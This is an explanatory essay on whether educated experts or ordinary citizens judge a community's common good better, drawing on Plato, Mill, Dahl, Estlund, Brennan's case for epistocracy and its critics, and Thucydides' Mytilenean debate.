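# Are clever citizens or ordinary ones better judges of collective interests?

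## What does it take to judge a collective interest well?

A collective interest is what is good for the members of a community taken together, as distinct from what benefits one person or group among them. People have disagreed at least since Plato about who can judge it best. Some hold that intelligent and reflective people see the common good more clearly and should have more say in public decisions. Others answer that clever people are well placed to mislead a community, and that ordinary people's judgement stays closer to what citizens share. Philosophers still debate the question, and psychologists and political scientists have collected evidence on parts of it.

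A town deciding whether to build a bridge across its river has to judge both means and ends. Residents need to know whether the design will carry the traffic, what it will cost, and how many minutes it will save, which are questions about the means of getting what they want. They also have to settle which ends they want the policy to serve, such as shorter journeys, quiet for the families on the bank, or money left over for the school. An engineer's training helps a great deal in working out the load on the piers, but hardly at all in deciding how much commuting time is worth one street's quiet. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought that nearly all public decisions involve such trade-offs. In *On Democracy* (1998), he gives the example of a wilderness that a government can preserve only if miners lose their jobs. He argues that evidence about the jobs is necessary, but that no amount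 of it settles the matter.

To judge the bridge well for the whole town, a person must be good at finding answers and must be looking for one that suits the town. A judge's ability (c) is the probability that the judge picks the option that serves the judge's own aim. Congruence (g) is the probability that this aim favours the same option as the collective interest. An engineer whose firm hopes to win the contract may have a high c but a doubtful g. A shopkeeper who will use the bridge as often as the average resident, and pay the average share of its cost, may have a high g but little idea whether the bridge is worth the money.

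### What "clever" covers

The word "clever" covers several qualities. Intelligence is general reasoning ability as tests measure it. *Students' intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling* quotes the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, who defines it as an ability to reason, plan, solve problems and learn from experience, and adds that it is "not merely book learning". Knowledge is what a person has learned about a subject, and education is the schooling that supplies some of it. Expertise is knowledge and practised skill in a particular field. Dahl asks whether anyone would rather have a theoretical physicist than a good mechanic repair a car, though the physicist presumably has the higher test score. Reflection is deliberately checking and revising a first answer.

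Each extra year of schooling raises intelligence scores by 1 to 5 IQ points, according to Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's meta-analysis of 42 studies. The gain is smaller at later stages of education. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* estimates it at 5.23 points for children who started school a year earlier, 2.06 for an additional year of basic education and 1.20 for an additional year of higher education. It also questions whether higher education produces any gain, because the research design behind that estimate is weak. A degree is therefore poor evidence that university made its holder a better reasoner, though it may show that universities admit people who already reason well.

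Reflection is harder to separate from intelligence. Psychologists usually measure it with the cognitive reflection test, a set of short problems that each invite a quick wrong answer. For example, if a drill and a hammer cost $330 together, and the drill costs $300 more than the hammer, how much is the hammer? In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024), two thirds of participants answered $30, and only 26% gave the correct answer, $15. The researchers disagreed among themselves about whether this is just a maths test, so they gave 4,407 people eight such items and eight ordinary maths problems of comparable difficulty. Scores on the two sets correlated at 0.75, but the reflection items better predicted people's beliefs, their choices about delay and risk, and their answers to trick questions without numbers, while the maths problems better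 predicted plain numeracy. When the researchers told participants which answers were wrong and let them try again, the average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight, and the test then behaved more like a maths test. Part of the original score therefore seems to come from stopping to think unprompted. Glöckner and Jekel (2026), in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, more cautiously treat the test as a mixture of reflective disposition and cognitive ability, so they measured intelligence separately and controlled for it.

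Most studies measure only one of these qualities and use it as a proxy for the rest. Savadori, Dickson and colleagues (2022) report in *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* that research on whether knowledge drives political camps apart has mostly used education. The choice of measure can change the result. They describe a study of how people perceived the risk of COVID-19, in which skill with numbers interacted with ideology, but the interaction disappeared once the researchers accounted for verbal ability. The effect of using education also varies by issue. *Understanding factual belief polarization* found that education was associated with wider disagreement about the facts of climate change but made no significant difference on immigration. For political knowledge, *What is the best proxy for political knowledge in surveys?* recommends a person's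 stated interest in politics as the best of the substitutes it compared, though many people who follow politics closely still get it wrong.

### Four claims that can come apart

The old dispute bundles together four claims, and each can be true or false whatever the others are:

- Clever people know better than others which means will bring about a given end.
- Clever people know better than others which ends a community should pursue.
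- Clever people are more likely than others to put their own aims ahead of the community's.
- Many ordinary judgements, combined, track the interests that the people making them share.

The case for rule by experts depends on the experts having several qualities at once. Dahl calls such rule guardianship, after the Guardians who govern in Plato's *Republic*. In an essay drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, he writes that guardians would need instrumental knowledge, moral knowledge and virtue, in the old sense of a capacity and will to pursue the public good. People who recommend the clever as rulers tend to assume they have this virtue and argue only that they have the knowledge.

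It is easiest to believe that some people know more than others about means, such as how to build a bridge. But Dahl doubts that any group has, or could have, expert knowledge that settles how best to look after the homeless or how large a defence budget a country needs. He is firmer about ends. He holds that choosing between security and equality, or deciding how much of one to give up for the other, is an ethical judgement that cannot be made scientifically. That seems right, but it does not follow that everyone weighs ends equally well. Even without a science of ends, one person may be better than another at noticing who will lose a house to the bridge's approach road.

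Dahl's evidence on self-interest is about power. He quotes Lord Acton on its tendency to corrupt and Benjamin Franklin on ambition and avarice, and he expects even guardians who start out worthy to abuse their position within a few years or generations. Stupid guardians would presumably do the same, so this evidence doesn't show whether clever ones are worse. A judge's aims can also differ from the public's without any ambition. Dahl cites John Stuart Mill's complaint of 1861 that Parliament, elected without working-class votes, never looked at a question with the eyes of a working man. Mill did not accuse its members of meaning any harm, but their congruence was low, and they may not have known it.

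The claim about combined judgements is compatible with all the others. Even if each resident knows less about bridges than the engineer, the residents' joint verdict may be better than the engineer's if their mistakes cancel out, or if each knows something about one particular street. But they may also all make the same mistake.

### The problem of the standard

We can say who judged a collective interest well only if we know the right answer. If a town builds a bridge, it will eventually find out whether the bridge stands up. Whether the town should have built it is harder to know, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the money had gone to a school instead. A researcher who treats either expert consensus or the majority's settled opinion as the right answer ensures that the group that supplied it will score well.

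The philosopher Fabienne Peter uses this difficulty to argue against defending democracy by its results. In *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy*, Peter (2016) imagines a much simpler bridge decision than the one above. It depends only on whether the planned bridge is stable, which the town engineer is competent to judge. The engineer has what she calls epistemic authority, meaning that the engineer's claim gives other people sufficient reason to believe it. A vote on stability would be redundant, "or perhaps even crazy". From this she derives the authority dilemma. If somebody has the authority to say which decision is correct, a community can either follow that person, which is not democratic, or insist on voting for some reason other than that votes find the correct decision.

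One reply is that nobody has to certify each decision if the procedure is generally reliable. The philosopher David Estlund holds a similar view. He asks only that a democratic procedure be the best available at finding right answers, or close to it, and better than random, on terms that all qualified points of view can accept. Peter answers that somebody must still be in a position to say which procedure finds the truth most often, so the need for an authority remains. The Condorcet jury theorem has a similar problem. According to the theorem, if independent voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. But one has to know some right answers to establish that actual voters are right more often than wrong.

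Peter thinks the choice between experts and citizens depends on the issue, so she does not conclude that engineers should run everything. Her contrasting case is a minimum wage. Economists disagree about whether it will raise unemployment, as do politicians and families, and neither side can show that the other has made an error. The two sides are then epistemic peers, people who consider each other equally likely to be mistaken. The same is true of two friends splitting a restaurant bill when one calculates £26 each and the other £28, so both have reason to doubt their sums. If the second friend had said £280, more than the whole bill, the first could safely ignore it. Peter thinks democratic deliberation belongs in disagreements between peers, where no authority can settle the question and each side should hear the other out.

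The dilemma looks weaker because one can have evidence about who tends to find the right answer without knowing the answer. A patient who doesn't know what is wrong with her can still learn from past cases that one clinic diagnoses better than another. In *Betting Democracy on Epistemology* (2024), the philosopher Michael Hannon defends epistemic arguments for democracy along these lines. He proposes to assess how reliable political procedures are on less disputed questions and then extend the result to disputed ones. For the less disputed questions in politics, he borrows Estlund's list of "primary bads", such as famine, genocide and economic collapse, which any reasonable person wants to avoid. Democracies do comparatively well at avoiding them. Critics object that the list also includes war, and that some wars are just. A larger problem for the question of who judges better is that the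 record compares whole systems of government. Every modern democracy employs engineers and economists, and few dictatorships select their rulers for wisdom, so nobody can tell from the record how much credit ordinary citizens deserve.

Hannon also uses questions outside politics to gauge how well people judge. In one logic puzzle, people see four cards and must say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct choice is the vowel and the odd number. About 15% of people get this right alone, and up to 80% do after group discussion. This is good evidence for talking things over, but the puzzle has an answer that one person can demonstrate to the rest, and Hannon accepts that critics can question whether the result carries over to politics. It is also poor evidence for favouring ordinary judgement over clever judgement,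 since a group may succeed because its sharpest member explains the answer.

Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected citizens hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations, come closer to real political decision-making. Researchers question members before and after about the facts and the arguments for and against a policy, without having to decide beforehand which policy is right. Members generally become better informed, but this shows better judgement only if better-informed opinions are closer to the truth, and anyone who uses new facts to defend an old position is a counterexample. Critics add that a moderated meeting of a hundred people is very different from a national election. Hannon partly concedes this, but he uses the assemblies mainly to show that one can measure how well a procedure works without taking sides on the policy, and they are sufficient evidence for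 that.

His last reply sets a lower standard, asking whether a decision improved on the status quo rather than whether it was the right one. He takes an example from the political theorist Felix Gerlsbeck. In a country with sluggish growth, a stimulus package and a tax cut might both help, and people can agree that either beats doing nothing while still disagreeing about which is better. This standard avoids much of the disagreement about ideals, although it still requires a guess about what would have happened without the decision. It is also too coarse to rank decisions that both meet it. If the engineer's bridge and the residents' bridge would both be better than no bridge, the standard doesn't show whether the engineer or the residents judged better.

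A more radical solution is to give up the fixed standard. *Epistemic Democracy Without Truth* (Fuerstein, 2019) attributes this move to the American philosopher John Dewey, for whom a decision succeeds if the people who made it are satisfied with it on reflection. People can actually apply this test, but it makes the public the judge of its own decisions. A town may be content with its bridge because nobody worked out what else the money could have paid for.

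### Fairness and accuracy

Many political philosophers think that democracy does not need to pass any such test. On their procedural view, democracy is legitimate because of how it treats people, and an equal vote expresses each citizen's equal standing however well or badly citizens use it. Epistemic democrats hold that a tendency to reach good decisions is at least part of what justifies democracy. Hannon splits their position into a normative thesis, that democratic procedures must have some power to find right answers to be legitimate, and a descriptive thesis, that they do have this power. One can accept either thesis and reject the other. A strict proceduralist, for example, rejects the normative thesis but may accept or reject the descriptive one.

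Dahl starts from the moral judgement that every person's good counts equally, which he calls intrinsic equality. He does not find this self-evident, and he defends it partly on prudence, since a citizen who cannot count on controlling the government is safer under a rule that gives everyone's interests equal consideration. But he also sees that equal consideration does not yet amount to democracy, because a guardian could sincerely accept it and claim to know best how to serve everyone equally. To justify equal votes, Dahl adds that nobody is so clearly better qualified as to deserve final authority, and that governments neglect people who have no voice. Both claims are partly about results, so his case for political equality is less purely procedural than it first looks, and anyone who doubts their factual basis can challenge it.

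Proceduralists have a reason not to base legitimacy on results. If legitimacy depends on accuracy, evidence that citizens judge badly would support epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to those judged more knowledgeable. Hannon, who himself finds procedural defences of democracy compelling, rejects this argument because an unwelcome conclusion does not make a premise false. He would rather have critics grant that democracy is good at finding right answers and then say what the epistemic case leaves out. Peter has moved towards combining the procedural and epistemic views. In *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy* (2023), she argues that legitimate decisions must both respect the citizens' will and respond to evidence about what there is most reason to do, and she asks what to make of an elected government that fails to protect its population from climate change.

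A vote can be fair to every resident without being likely to reach the right decision. A coin toss also treats residents alike, but it can't show whether a bridge is strong enough. Someone can consistently believe that all the residents have a right to an equal vote on building the bridge and still expect them to get it wrong.

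## What is the case for giving the knowledgeable more say?

Anyone who expects the residents to get the bridge wrong could instead give more say to the people most likely to get it right. Plato made the classic argument for this. In Book VI of *The Republic*, his character Socrates describes a ship whose captain is bigger and stronger than the crew, but a little deaf, short-sighted and not much of a navigator. The sailors all want to steer, though none of them has learned how, and they insist that nobody can teach it. They drug the captain, help themselves to the stores, and praise the seamanship of whoever helped them take over. A true pilot has to study the seasons, the stars and the winds, but this crew would call him a star-gazer and a good-for-nothing.

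Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governing a city well takes a skill that people have to learn, as steering a ship does.
2. Few people have learned it, and the rest cannot tell who has.
3. Where everyone's safety depends on a skill, the people who have it should be in charge.
4. The people who have this skill would use it for the good of everyone aboard.
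5. So those few should govern.

The ship illustrates the first three premises, and Plato argues for the fourth separately. Socrates thinks that a strong desire in one direction weakens the others, like a stream diverted into a new channel, so a person who really loves truth will care little for money. On this view, the right kind of ability (c) brings congruence (g) with it. Another character, Adeimantus, objects that most people who keep up philosophy become very odd or outright rogues, and that the best of them are useless. Socrates agrees, but blames the uselessness on cities that will not employ philosophers and the roguery on bad upbringing, which he thinks does the most harm to the most gifted. This considerably weakens the fourth premise, since a city that picks rulers for their gifts chooses among the people whom a bad education makes most dangerous.

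Plato also wrote the best-known reply to the second premise. In his dialogue *Protagoras*, Socrates points out that the Athenian assembly listens only to experts on technical matters but lets anyone speak on how to govern the city. Protagoras, a professional teacher, defends the Athenians with a myth. Early humans knew the crafts, but whenever they gathered in cities they wronged one another and scattered again, so Zeus sent Hermes to bring them respect and a sense of justice. Hermes asked whether to give these to only a few people, as with medicine, where one doctor is enough for many patients. Zeus told him to give everyone a share, because cities could not exist if only a few people had one.

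The myth is a good reason to give everyone a voice, but it doesn't show that everyone has an equal share of political virtue. Protagoras charges for lessons in it, so he can hardly think that all his pupils arrive with as much as he has. People also can't use a sense of justice to work out whether the piers of a bridge will hold.

### Extra votes for the educated

John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), accepted that nearly everyone should have a vote but denied that the votes should be equal. When two people with a shared interest in some business disagree about it, one has to give way, and Mill thought it more unjust for the person with better judgement to yield. He admitted that nobody can reliably tell which of two individuals is wiser, but he thought people could make approximate comparisons between large groups. He also thought it insulting to be denied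 any say, but not to be given a smaller say than others.

Under universal suffrage, most British voters would have been manual labourers. Mill feared this would lead to a low standard of political intelligence and to "class legislation", meaning laws that a majority passes in the interest of its own class. He wanted to give the educated extra votes as a guard against both. He also thought it bad for people's characters to live under a constitution that gives ignorance as much power as knowledge.

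Mill rejected wealth as a qualification for extra votes because it depends too much on luck. Since Britain had no trustworthy national examination, he proposed to award them by occupation. A foreman would rank above an ordinary labourer, and a banker or manufacturer above a tradesman, provided they had done the job successfully for perhaps three years. Graduates and members of the professions would also qualify, and Mill insisted that even the poorest person be able to earn the extra votes by passing a voluntary examination. But occupation is a poor way to exclude the influence of wealth. Mill even wanted to keep, for the time being, the rule that let some men vote in two constituencies, although he knew that it rewarded wealth more than intelligence.

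Mill didn't much mind how many extra votes a person got, as long as the privileged voters, or the class they mainly belong to, never outweighed everybody else, because then they could practise class legislation themselves. This limit leaves less room for extra votes as more people become educated. If 20 voters in 100 are educated, three votes each give them 60 against the others' 80, which Mill would allow, but five votes each give them 100, which he would not. If 40 voters in 100 are educated, even two votes each give them 80 against 60.

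Many interpreters have read Mill's proposal for plural voting as a temporary measure to ease the transition to universal suffrage. *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues that he meant it to last indefinitely. Mill's words favour this reading, since he calls equal voting wrong in principle and better only than inequality based on irrelevant grounds.

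In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), David Estlund rejects Mill's scheme of unequal votes but regards it as probably the best version of epistocracy. Aristotle objected to rule by a tiny elite because even the wisest person decides better after deliberating with others, much as the top few students would beat the top student if they could take a test together. Mill can accept this point, since his scheme lets everyone take part. Estlund observes that the benefit of hearing many people does not show that their votes must count equally.

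### A right to competent voters

Jason Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, goes further than Mill and would take the vote away from some people altogether. He imagines a jury that convicts after ignoring the trial, a jury that convicts because of wishful thinking and bizarre conspiracy theories, and a jury of Christians that convicts a defendant for being a Muslim. In each case the jurors later admit what they did. Brennan thinks no government may knowingly enforce such a verdict. He derives from this a competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, as a result of a decision made by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body, or made in an incompetent or unreasonable way.

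The principle is about how people decide, whether or not they turn out to be right. If a doctor lets a witchdoctor choose a drug by reading the letters in alphabet soup, the doctor wrongs the patient even if the drug is the correct one. Similarly, a jury that decides a case negligently wrongs the defendant, even if it took care over other cases. Brennan extends the principle to governments because, like juries, they make high-stakes decisions and impose them by force. Voters choose who governs, so he concludes that citizens have a right to competent voters and that universal suffrage violates it.

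The jury analogy supports the principle better than it supports an examination for voters. Courts choose jurors at random, remove those who show bias, and make the rest sit through the evidence, but they do not test general knowledge. They also remove jurors who have a stake in the case. Every voter has a stake in an election, so applying the analogy strictly would disqualify everybody. The jurors in Brennan's examples also admit that they decided badly, which voters seldom do.

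In *Against Democracy* (2016), Brennan adds evidence that actual voters fall short, most of it from the United States, which Tulenheimo and Ronzitti review in detail in *Democracy and Knowledge* (2024). Average political knowledge is very low, and some voters hold systematically false beliefs. Brennan argues that voters stay uninformed because learning about politics takes effort and one vote almost never decides anything. The economist Steven Landsburg calculated that an American was more likely to win the Powerball jackpot several times in a row than to decide the 2004 presidential election. Brennan thinks voters mostly try to serve the national interest, so his complaint is mostly about their ability.

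He recommends experimenting with epistocracy, and he considers several forms of it:

- An examination that people must pass before they may vote.
- Votes weighted by political knowledge, perhaps with a statistical correction for race, income and sex.
- An "enfranchisement lottery", an idea of Claudio López-Guerra's, in which a random group of citizens studies and deliberates before electing representatives for everyone.
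- An epistocratic council, whose members pass a demanding examination and may veto laws.
- "Government by simulated oracle", in which statisticians estimate what the same public would want if it were well informed.

Tulenheimo and Ronzitti, drawing partly on the philosopher Åsa Wikforss, describe a difficulty for all such schemes, which is that competence does not settle what people should want. Dahl argued the same about ends. Democracy collects everyone's preferences without checking whether they are consistent, whereas epistocracy does check. But its defenders still have to say whose preferences it starts from.

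### "You may know better, but who made you boss?"

Estlund concedes more to the epistocrat than most critics do. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that some citizens are wiser than others and would act on their wisdom in good faith, but he denies that this gives them authority. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan in Cato Unbound, he imagines Caplan arguing that economists should have more votes because they know best. Estlund calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy. A roofer may be right that a house needs new tiles, but this does not entitle her to replace them and bill the owner.

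The objection rests on a requirement that Estlund calls general acceptability, which is that political power needs a justification that no one can reasonably reject. A man who rejects a constitution because it does not make him king has no reasonable objection. But Estlund says someone may reasonably refuse to accept that the pope knows best, even if the pope does. Any claim that one group of citizens is wiser will meet the same kind of refusal.

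Brennan accepts that expertise alone gives nobody power over others. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* approvingly quotes a passage in which he asks, "You may know better, but who made you boss?" He answers that he relies on an "anti-authority" claim, that incompetence is a reason for someone to have no power over other people. For example, a state can take away a dangerous driver's licence without giving good drivers power over anyone.

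Votes differ from driving licences, however, because taking them from some people gives the others more power. In an electorate of 1,000, each person has a thousandth of the power. If an examination removes 600 of them, each of the remaining 400 has a four-hundredth, two and a half times as much, and has it over 600 people with none. Brennan himself thinks that going from no power to a tiny share is morally significant and needs to be justified. The 600 could likewise demand a justification for losing their share. He would say that they had no right to it in the first place, but that answer depends on the examination being right about them, which Estlund's other objection puts in doubt.

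### Biases that nobody has measured

Estlund accepts that a well-educated population tends to rule more wisely, other things being equal. It does not follow that the educated part of a population would rule more wisely than the whole. The people who seek education might also be more racist than average, even after receiving it, and their racism might cancel whatever they learned. He calls this the demographic objection, and he thinks it is among the best reasons for rejecting the literacy tests that kept poor black citizens from voting in the American South. It applies even if every voter means well, because well-meaning people are still biased by their race, class and sex.

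The natural remedy is to give the extra votes to a subset of the educated that matches the population in race, class and gender. Estlund's doubter may then raise religion and sexual orientation, and the reformer can correct for these too. But the doubter may suspect that the group still contains too many racists, which nobody can realistically test. Or the doubter may have no particular bias in mind and only think it likely that some distorting trait is correlated with education. Estlund's example is that the educated might be more sexually frustrated and rule like puritans. He doesn't claim that any of this is true. For his argument, it is enough that the suspicion isn't crazy, given how privileged groups have ruled in the past.

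Brennan has two replies. In 2011 he conceded that restricted suffrage is unjust for these reasons, but only about as unjust as a minimum voting age (reported in Landa and Pevnick 2019, *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*). He considers universal suffrage worse, like enforcing every jury verdict even when we know the jury was incompetent. In 2018 he answered that some forms of epistocracy, in particular the simulated oracle, escape the objection because nobody loses a vote to a better-educated neighbour.

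The oracle removes the biases that statisticians know about. If few poor people are well informed, the model can give the answers of those few more weight. But well-informed poor people may differ from other poor people in ways that no survey has recorded, so Estlund's doubter can raise the same objection again. An objection that no evidence can answer also causes problems for other views. Estlund admits that the same argument defeats the claim that victims of injustice have special insight into that injustice, and that children's exclusion from voting is an important challenge for him. He does not commit to equal votes. I think his objection is persuasive against a test that people already have grounds to suspect, as in the American South, and much weaker when it rests on a trait that nobody can name.

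*Estlund on Epistocracy* also concludes that Estlund's argument fails to block every form of epistocracy, and offers a more modest reason against giving experts authority. The available options may depend on who is choosing. A town might pay a bridge toll that it voted for but refuse the same toll if a panel of engineers imposed it, so a mediocre choice by the residents could be better than the engineers' best one.

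### Would the knowledgeable be impartial?

Dogmatism is one trait that might accompany political knowledge and distort judgment. *Against Epistocracy* (2019), a reply to Brennan, appeals to a strong link between political knowledge and ideological dogmatism, and adds that social scientists often disagree with one another. Brennan himself divides citizens into hobbits, who neither know nor care much about politics, hooligans, who care intensely but mainly want their side to win, and vulcans, who weigh the evidence coolly. A knowledge test would keep out the hobbits, but plenty of hooligans would pass it. This does not show that informed citizens judge worse overall, since a dogmatic voter who knows the facts may still do better than an open-minded one who doesn't.

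Vandamme (2019), in *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, examines the council because he considers it the most plausible of Brennan's proposals. All citizens could vote on which competencies the examination should cover, and anyone could take it. He compares the council with ordinary elected government on rationality, meaning the choice of suitable means to whatever ends a government pursues, and on impartiality, meaning that policy favours no group for morally arbitrary reasons. He doubts that the council would be more rational, because it is hard to know in advance which skills future problems will need and because an examination tends to remove perspectives that are already scarce. But he grants for the sake of argument that it would be, and rests his case on impartiality.

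Members of the council might misrule deliberately, since they would not answer to the public and lobbyists would have strong reasons to court them. Brennan suggests making the council large, so that no single vote is worth much. This may reduce the temptation, but it would not stop members from misruling by accident. A member who has never been poor or an immigrant can sincerely want what is best for everyone and still misjudge how a policy will affect poor people or immigrants. She has perfect congruence, because she aims only at the common good, but she lacks a kind of ability that the examination is unlikely to test. Governments learn something about these effects from elections and party campaigns, though very imperfectly.

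Vandamme cites evidence that poor people often don't vote wisely in their own interest, and argues only that nobody else can be trusted to look after it better. He admits that arguments of this kind, made without trying out a council, have limited force. He also concedes that removing a few people from the electorate would probably do no harm, so he needs a further argument, about publicly treating people as equals, to justify universal suffrage. He doesn't object to a council that only advises.

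The comparison with courts is harder for Vandamme to answer. Brennan asks why anyone who lets constitutional judges strike down laws should object to a council with a veto. Vandamme replies that judges must justify their rulings by a body of rights that generations of citizens have shaped, while council members could appeal to their own superior judgement. This difference is real, but a constitution could also require the council to judge by a written standard. Vandamme's position is at least consistent, because he would give up strong judicial review if it could not be distinguished from the council's veto.

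### Elections as a way of finding able rulers

Landa and Pevnick think it is a mistake to treat representative government and epistocracy as rivals, as the argument so far has done. Under representative government, a few hundred people rule everyone else between elections. Landa and Pevnick argue that elections can produce unusually competent rulers in a way that avoids Estlund's objections.

Landa and Pevnick argue in part that holding office changes how people judge. A councillor's vote on a council of nine often decides the matter, while one resident's vote in a referendum of ten thousand almost never does, so the councillor has more reason to study the plans. They call this the pivotality effect. It could do harm by itself, since a decisive vote is also worth more to anyone who wants to misuse it, and they note that assemblies chosen purely by lottery have this weakness. The councillor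 must therefore also fear losing her seat if things go badly, which they call the accountability effect. Together, the two effects would make almost any reasonably able person a more careful judge. The effects would work even if all citizens started out equally competent, so nobody has to agree beforehand about who is wise.

The other part is selection. Voters can prefer abler candidates and replace those who disappoint them. If highly educated politicians turn out to share some harmful bias, voters who notice the results can elect someone else, whereas an examination would keep admitting the same sort of person. It is essential that voters can dismiss their rulers. Landa and Pevnick imagine a country that tests everyone's IQ every four years and lets only the top tenth vote. Its rulers would change from time to time, but both of Estlund's objections would still apply.

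This also answers part of Brennan's case. A voter who could not design an economic policy may still notice that the economy is doing badly, and judging results is easier than choosing among policies in advance. Politicians may behave well even when few people are watching, as long as voters could start paying attention. But voters who know a little can also push politicians towards popular mistakes, and a majority that shares a bias against a minority will not vote out politicians who act on it. Landa and Pevnick reply that the same majority would do no better in a referendum.

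They present this as what well-designed elections could achieve, and accept that many existing democracies fall well short. James Madison, whom they quote on the wisdom of elected representatives, warned in the same essay that men "of sinister designs" might win the votes and then betray the people. The mechanism also works best when results come quickly. Voters can reward a mayor for opening a bridge on time, but they can't vote her out if the piers crack thirty years later, because she will already have left office.

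## Do clever advisers mislead the public out of ambition?

The fear that able people will use their talents against the public is older than Plato's ship of state. Cleon, then the most influential politician in Athens, expressed this fear to the assembly in 427 BC, in a debate about whether to kill all the men of a defeated city.

Mytilene, the leading city on the island of Lesbos, had been a privileged ally of Athens, with its own walls and warships. It revolted during Athens's long war with Sparta, and a Peloponnesian fleet crossed the Aegean to help it. *The Mitylenian Debate*, an episode from Thucydides's history of the war, describes what the Athenians did after putting down the revolt. Furious, they voted to execute every adult man in the city and enslave the women and children, and they sent a galley to tell Paches, their general on Lesbos, to do it at once. The next day they began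 to regret it. The authorities agreed to hold another vote because they could see that most citizens wanted one.

Cleon, who had proposed the decree, argued against changing it. He told the Athenians that "ordinary men usually manage public affairs better than their more gifted fellows". He said that gifted people always want to appear wiser than the laws, so they attack every proposal and often ruin their cities. In his view, people who mistrust their own cleverness are content to follow the laws, and they judge speeches fairly because they aren't competing with the speaker. He claimed that anyone who now defended the Mytilenians must be either showing off or bribed. He also complained that the city bore the risks of these contests while the speakers took the prizes, and he blamed his audience for treating political debate as a show. He said they applauded each clever point almost before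 the speaker had made it and failed to see where it led.

A vain speaker and a bribed one have different aims, but either aim will match the city's interest only by luck. How much Cleon claimed for ordinary people is less clear. In Charles Foster Smith's translation of Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1919), they are "impartial judges rather than interested contestants", which would mean that their aims closely match the city's interest. But Andrews (2000), in *Cleon's hidden appeals (Thucydides 3.37–40)*, thinks the phrase means that ordinary people are content to be one another's equals, while intellectuals want higher status. This is a weaker claim, since a man with no wish to outshine his neighbours may still want the city to protect his farm at their expense.

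Cleon was an odd spokesman for plain people. His father owned a tannery and was rich enough to sponsor a winning festival chorus. McDonagh (2013), in *Thucydides' Mytilenean Debate*, observes that Cleon's attack on clever speaking is itself full of balanced phrases and verbal display. But most of what we know about Cleon comes from people who disliked him. Thucydides was exiled and, according to a tradition mentioned by Hall (2018) in *The Boys from Cydathenaeum*, blamed Cleon for it. Hall compares Cleon to Bob Crow, a British trade union leader whom later historians would badly misjudge if they had only two hostile newspapers to go on. Thucydides also reconstructed the speeches, keeping to the general sense of what was said but giving each speaker what the occasion seemed to require. The debate is therefore better evidence of the arguments Athenians knew than of Cleon's motives.

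### Diodotus on the cost of suspicion

Diodotus, who had also opposed the decree the day before, replied that a city harms itself by suspecting its advisers. A speaker accused only of ignorance can lose the vote and keep his reputation for honesty, but if opponents accuse him of taking money, people suspect him when he wins and think him both foolish and dishonest when he loses. Sensible people become afraid to speak, and the city loses the sure benefit of their advice because of a bribe that may never have existed. Since good advice arouses as much suspicion as bad, even the best adviser has to lie to be believed.

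His remedy was to reduce what advisers could win or lose. A wise city would not heap honours on its successful speakers or disgrace the unlucky ones, so nobody would have much reason to flatter the crowd. He also complained that speakers had to answer for bad policies while the citizens who had voted for them did not. If both suffered equally, he thought, the citizens would judge more calmly.

On Mytilene, Diodotus set justice aside and asked what would be useful to Athens. He argued that the threat of death does not stop rebels, because they always expect to win. But rebels who know they will die anyway have no reason to surrender early, so Athens would have to pay for a long siege and then take over a ruin that could pay no tribute. Killing the common people of Mytilene would also alienate the common people of other cities, who were mostly friendly to Athens.

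Diodotus added that Mytilene's commoners had taken no part in the revolt and had surrendered the city as soon as they had weapons. McDonagh points out that this doesn't fit Thucydides's earlier account, in which the commoners demand a share of the remaining grain and threaten to hand over the city if they don't get it. The oligarchs then come to terms with the Athenians. Diodotus had said that good advisers must lie, so he may have been lying here.

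Diodotus won narrowly on a show of hands. The Athenians sent a second galley after the first, which had a start of about a day and a night. The second crew ate at the oars and slept in turns, while the first was in no hurry to deliver such an order. Paches had just read the decree and was preparing to carry it out when the second ship arrived. On Cleon's motion, the Athenians still executed slightly more than a thousand men they considered the ringleaders.

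Cleon used the argument against clever people to try to stop a city from reconsidering a massacre. The argument could still be right, since people can use a true premise in a bad cause. But Cleon gave his audience no way to tell a clever speaker who was misleading them from one who was right, so he could use the argument against anyone who argued well for changing course. The debate also doesn't show clever people on one side and ordinary people on the other. The same assembly voted for the massacre in anger and then narrowly against it after hearing both sides, which is better evidence for the value of reflection than for the judgement of either group.

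### From ambition to position

The Florentine writer Niccolò Machiavelli had a better reason for trusting ordinary people. In *Whether the guardianship of public freedom is safer*, a chapter of his *Discourses on Livy* from the 1510s, he asks whether nobles or commoners should guard a republic's freedom. One argument for the commoners is that a thing is safest with the people who least want to misuse it. Nobles want to dominate others, while commoners mostly want not to be dominated, so commoners have less to gain from destroying freedom. This argument is only about congruence and doesn't depend on how clever either group is.

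Machiavelli sees that history favours the nobles, since Sparta and Venice, which relied on their nobles, stayed free longer than Rome, which relied on its commons. A defender of the nobles could add that the Roman commons wanted much more than to be left alone. They obtained one of the two consulships, demanded the other, then claimed the remaining high offices, and finally backed men who could attack the nobility, which led to the rise of the general Marius and the ruin of Rome. Machiavelli concludes that a republic that wants to expand should copy Rome, and one content to preserve itself may copy Venice and Sparta. He still thinks that people who have power usually cause more trouble than people who want it, because they never feel secure unless they are gaining more, and their position makes it easier for them to get it.

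In a later chapter, *That a people is wiser and more constant than a prince*, he claims that ordinary people have good judgement as well, and that they seldom fail to choose the sounder view when they hear two equally able speakers on opposite sides. He also says that in several hundred years of elections the Romans made fewer than four appointments they had reason to regret. He thinks princes are better at framing laws and peoples at maintaining them, and that both go wrong when no law restrains them.

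The requirement that the speakers be equally able suggests that a city can protect itself from a clever speaker by having another one on the other side, without distrusting cleverness in general. The Mytilenians had Diodotus, but families who will lose their houses to a bridge may have nobody to answer the contractor's engineer.

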